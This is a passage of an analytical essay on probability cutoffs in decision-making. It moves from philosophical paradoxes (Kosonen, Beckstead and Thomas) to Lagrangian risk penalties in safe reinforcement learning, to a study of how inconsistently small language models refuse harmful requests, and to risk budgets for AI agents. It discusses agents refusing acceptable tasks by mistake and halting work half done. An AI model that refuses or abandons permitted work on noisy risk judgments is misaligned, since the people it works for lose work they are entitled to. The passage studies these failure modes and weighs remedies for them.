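Proposed cutoffs vary widely. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk reasonable people ignored. Condorcet, in the same century, suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's cutoff, but accepts that people may reasonably choose different cutoffs.

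No cutoff rules out all the gambles it was meant to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider a cutoff of 0.001%. If value has no upper limit, an agent would still give up any certain benefit for a 0.0011% chance of a large enough one, which is hardly more sensible than taking a 0.001% chance. They mention the reply that the cutoff may be vague, just as the line between foolish and reasonable long shots is vague. A vague cutoff may describe human judgment well, but a program that has to choose still needs some rule for borderline cases.

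The decision also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose an agent can release a software update worth 4 units. Ten components each have a 0.1% chance of failing, no two can fail together, and any failure would lose 1,000 units. The agent ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.5%.

| How the agent treats the risk | Expected loss it counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
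| One outcome, "the update fails", at 1% | 10 | don't release |
| Ten outcomes at 0.1% each | 0 | release |
| Ignore only the worst 0.5% and best 0.5% of the distribution | 5.05 | don't release |

Nothing about the update differs between the first two rows, but splitting the 1% risk into ten makes it disappear.

Kosonen discusses the natural reply of counting outcomes as one if the agent is indifferent between them. The ten failures then add up to 1% again. But if they cause losses of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 units and so on, the agent is no longer indifferent, and the probability of each falls below the cutoff. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. Anyone should want to play, but every payoff has a probability below the cutoff, so the agent has no outcomes left to weigh.

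The last row of the table shows a better version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends of the distribution, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome no longer changes the result, and small differences in cost barely change it. But the agent still ignores about half of the 1% risk here, and it would ignore a total risk of 0.49% entirely.

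Ignoring an event also distorts every other choice that involves it. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent that has excluded a possibility will not take any bet on it. An agent that ignores the chance of a fire will not pay a cent for a fire extinguisher. If the extinguisher were free, the simplest version of the rule would leave the agent indifferent to having it, although it can only help. Using ignored outcomes as tiebreakers fixes that case, but Kosonen shows that this version can still rank a plainly better option below a worse one in more complicated cases.

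### Paying for what you already have

Kosonen's most serious objection is that a neglect cutoff can lead an agent into a sure loss over a sequence of choices. The following example uses a 1% cutoff:

1. The agent holds a ticket with a 1.5% chance of winning $10, which it values at 15 cents.
2. If the ticket wins, someone will offer to exchange the $10 for a 50% chance of $100. The agent knows it would accept, because it values that chance at $50.
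3. Looking ahead, the agent realizes that keeping the ticket amounts to a 0.75% chance of $100. That is below the cutoff, so the ticket now seems worthless.
4. The agent pays 5 cents to switch to a ticket that is identical except that no exchange will follow.

By keeping the first ticket and declining the exchange, it would have had the same chance of $10 and saved 5 cents.

An agent could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to decline the exchange and keeping to that decision. Kosonen argues that this policy leads to very bad choices in other cases. Suppose that an agent has a 98% chance of gaining a cent, and otherwise will be offered a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of a cent. At the start, the overall chance of disaster is 0.98%, so the agent ignores it and resolves to take the gamble. If the gamble is then offered, the agent accepts a 49% chance of disaster for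 a chance at a cent, when it could have declined and gained nothing. A mission-wide risk budget has a similar flaw, since it can permit certain failure after an unlikely event.

In defense of cutoffs, Nicholas Smith and Monton answered an earlier objection of this type by proposing that agents evaluate relevantly similar choices together, but Kosonen finds that this does not help with the ticket. A defender could also say that the agent never had the option of keeping the ticket, because it knew it would accept the exchange. Kosonen replies that the agent's own preferences removed that option, and those preferences are what the argument criticizes. In practice, the trap also requires someone who knows the agent's cutoff and can arrange offers on either side of it, so it seems more of a threat to an agent that strangers can study and test repeatedly than to a person making a single decision.

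Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* instead argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a very small probability, which can justify rounding it to zero. This is plausible for anything estimated from data. By the sampling rule given earlier, estimating a one-in-a-billion risk to within 10% would take about 100 billion simulated runs. But coarse evidence is also a poor basis for concluding that a probability is below the cutoff.

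### What the alternatives cost

Rejecting the neglect cutoff also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

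"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that any theory of how to value risky options must do at least one of three things. It can give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a vast gain (recklessness). It can in some cases refuse a slightly lower chance of a larger payoff, no matter how much larger the payoff is (timidity). Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

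A neglect cutoff is one form of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas consider its behavior near the cutoff especially implausible. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the cutoff would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Putting an upper limit on value avoids this but gives strange results at ordinary probabilities. If ten billion happy years is already close to the limit, an agent tossing a fair coin would not accept one extra second of misery on tails to raise the prize for heads from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ happy years. Reckless theories conflict with basic principles about when one gamble is better than another, and they prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward that is certain.

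Beckstead and Thomas do not claim that any of these options is acceptable. Their comparison leaves out a further drawback of the neglect cutoff for machines. The cutoff's worst verdicts occur only in a narrow band of probabilities, and an agent that estimates probabilities from limited data cannot tell which side of that band the true probability is on.

### A price on risk that the agent learns

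Evidence about refusal cutoffs comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A designer can also limit the average of some unwanted quantity. If that average is the share of runs that end in a crash, the limit is a chance constraint.

Many methods enforce the limit through a price. The policy learns to maximize reward − λ·cost, while the training program adjusts the price λ after each batch of runs:

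new λ = max(0, λ + η·(average cost − limit))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when the policy is over budget and can fall when it is safely under.

A risk penalty updated this way may never settle. In the two-route problem with a 1% limit, the routes tie at a penalty of 10. At 9.8, the best policy takes route B, whose risk is 1.5%, so with η = 1 the penalty rises to 10.3. The best policy then switches to route A, whose risk is 0.5%, and the penalty falls back to 9.8. The route changes at every update, and the average risk is exactly 1%, although neither route has that risk. A real policy takes time to learn, and if it responded ten updates late, the penalty would swing between 5 and 15 and the policy would stay on route B for 20 updates at a time.

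Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reported these swings in learning systems, where they led agents to violate their constraints during training. They recognized the usual update as integral control, which reacts to the accumulated excess over the limit, and added one term that reacts to the current excess and another that reacts to its trend. The added terms damped the swings and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks.

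Instability persists despite that remedy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a widely recognized challenge even for methods with a single Lagrange multiplier, the weight placed on constraint violations. It is worse when a neural network learns a separate multiplier for every state. The network can penalize safe states near a hazard too heavily, and it can stop assigning a high multiplier to a dangerous state as the policy stops visiting it. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilize learning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead estimates the disturbances that push the level of constraint violation off target and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation than earlier methods, but only in simulation.

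*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a fixed policy with average cost c and limit d, where the training program picks the penalty weight λ that minimizes λ(d − c). The best weight is zero when c is slightly below d and the highest allowed value when c is slightly above it. This jump occurs even when the program knows c exactly, so better estimates would not remove this cause of instability. Adding a term κλ²/2 makes the weight rise gradually, because the best value is then zero below the limit and (c − d)/κ above it, up to the maximum. According to the paper, a weight that stays at zero until a violation occurs can lag behind the policy. The paper's method also accounts for how much cost varies between runs.

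All of this happens during training. The penalty stops changing once the designer ends training and fixes the policy. In the two-route example, however, half of the possible stopping times would leave a policy that always takes the forbidden route.

### Language models that decide differently each time

Language-model agents seldom compare a calculated risk with a numerical cutoff. They read a request and either act or refuse, and the same model can do both on the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how random each word choice is. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

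| Model | Label changed across seeds, temperature 0 | Label changed across seeds, temperature 1 | Label changed in all 20 runs taken together | Fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |

*Percentages are shares of the 876 requests.*

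The fourth column makes the models look less steady than they usually are. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, and its runs are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will not refuse in at least one of 20 runs. Two runs would differ only 9.5% of the time. When Larsen pooled all temperatures, a single Llama run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

Some of the changes come from the labeling. With a different model as judge, Llama's label changed on 32% of requests instead of 27.3%, and at temperature 0 at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 were noise from the judge alone. A changed label may also mean only that the model went from refusing to answering partially. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the much stronger models that companies now use as agents.

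The pattern across topics resembles what happens near a cutoff. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed. The model complied in 46% of runs on these requests. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that instability concentrates where the boundary of harm is ambiguous. This fits the idea that noisy judgments cross a threshold most often when they start near it, but it does not show that the models compare a risk with any threshold.

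Wording may matter too. Requests with several sentences tended to be less stable, and those with obviously harmful words more stable, but both correlations were weak (−0.21 and 0.18). They compare different requests, so they provide little evidence about the effect of rewording a single request. Larsen also notes that earlier research on whether models can judge their own uncertainty dealt with factual accuracy and left open whether their refusals are similarly well calibrated. An agent that had to state a risk and compare it with a 1% limit would depend on that calibration.

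### Likelihood in written rules

Developers also write rules of conduct for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models, includes firm prohibitions called hard constraints. When a model is unsure what an action will lead to, a rule against causing some outcome needs a probability cutoff somewhere between any chance and certainty. A rule that covers any chance of harm forbids the drive to the pharmacy, while one that covers only certain harm permits a 90% chance of disaster. The rule can state the cutoff or leave it to the model's judgment.

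A word such as "likely" sets that cutoff only roughly. Two models that both estimate a 60% chance of harm would treat it differently if one takes "likely" to mean more than 50% and the other takes it to mean more than 70%. The same model might also interpret the word differently in different contexts.

How much instability near a cutoff matters depends on how the model decides cases below it. Suppose a harm would do 1,000 units of damage and fulfilling a request would bring 10 units of benefit. A model that weighs the two refuses once the probability of harm passes 1%. Adding a prohibition that starts at 50% would change its decision only if the request were worth more than 500 units. Decisions near a high cutoff should therefore be fairly stable if the model also weighs harms against benefits, because few of them depend on the cutoff. The prohibition would matter mostly when someone had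 persuaded the model that the benefits were enormous, or when the model had weighed harm against benefit incorrectly. This is an inference about how such rules combine, not a finding about any particular model.

### Which control failures carry over

A plan jump requires a hard limit, widely separated options, and a better option whose risk is almost exactly at the limit. Acting and refusing are widely separated, so an AI agent with a strict refusal cutoff should be prone to jumps. The sudden change in the risk penalty in constrained reinforcement learning is a proven example of the same mathematics. Larsen's results are not an example, because the answers changed while the requests stayed the same. The most natural remedies to borrow are a penalty on risk and intermediate options, such as a partial answer or a request for confirmation. Randomizing between options seems less suitable. A language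 model that samples its words already randomizes, but nobody has chosen the probabilities to meet a risk limit, and someone harmed in one run would gain little from better outcomes in other runs.

The evidence is strongest for flips caused by estimation error. They need only a noisy judgment near a cutoff, and Larsen observed changes of this kind when the request stayed the same. Taking a majority vote over several runs works like using more simulated samples. If a model refuses 80% of the time, the majority of 3 independent runs refuses 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs refuses 99% of the time. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Voting makes decisions more consistent but cannot correct a mistake that every run shares, just as more samples cannot correct a wrong wind model.

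The agent could also apply an equivalent of constraint tightening by acting only if the model grants the request in all three of three runs. A request that the model grants in 20% of runs would then get through less than 1% of the time, but one that it grants in 90% of runs would get through only 73% of the time. As with stricter sample limits, this reduces dangerous errors but increases unnecessary refusals.

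Chattering also requires an agent to reconsider the same question repeatedly during one task. Larsen tested separate requests, so the results don't show how often this happens. Stooke and colleagues reported a closely related oscillation, but it occurs between training updates. If an agent checks its permission before each of 50 steps, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a mistaken refusal, it would finish an acceptable task only about 8% of the time. When it stops, it might leave the work half done.

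Hysteresis could help. If the agent paused after a refusal and abandoned the task only when a second check also led to a refusal, it would finish 88% of the time. But it would stop a dangerous step only 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single check. Rules borrowed from safety filters would instead make the agent stop at the first refusal and resume only after several clear checks, which suits tasks in which a pause is harmless.

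A model that only answers questions seems unlikely to lose feasibility, because it can nearly always decline. An agent that acts in the world can lose it when stopping is itself risky. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system and finds a fault after shutting down the old one. Continuing might corrupt the records, and stopping leaves doctors without them, so both options may exceed the risk limit. To meet the requirement of recursive feasibility, the agent should check before each step that it will still have an acceptable way to stop afterward. Here, it would keep the old system running until the new one had passed its tests. If no permitted option remains, the agent can choose the option that exceeds the limit least and report by how much, as controllers with relaxed constraints do.

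The problem of renewed budgets arises whenever an agent applies the same risk limit afresh to every action. It is the problem most certain to carry over to AI agents, because it follows from arithmetic. Tiny risks add up over many actions, as they do over Starlink's maneuvers, and a widely used model may take many millions of actions. A neglect cutoff makes the problem worse, because each copy of the model treats its own share of the risk as zero. Kosonen gives the example of a person firing into the air above a crowd. The chance of hitting any particular person is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone.

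A risk budget shared by all copies of a model would address this in principle, much as a mission-wide budget does for a single vehicle. The developer would have to add up the copies' risks and tighten the limit for each copy as their number grows. Each copy's decisions would then depend on what the others were doing, so it might refuse a request that it would have granted when they were less active. As in Blau's dilemma, a limit on each action can also give an agent a reason to skip a free safety check. A developer could remove that incentive by penalizing risk below the limit as well as forbidding risk above it.
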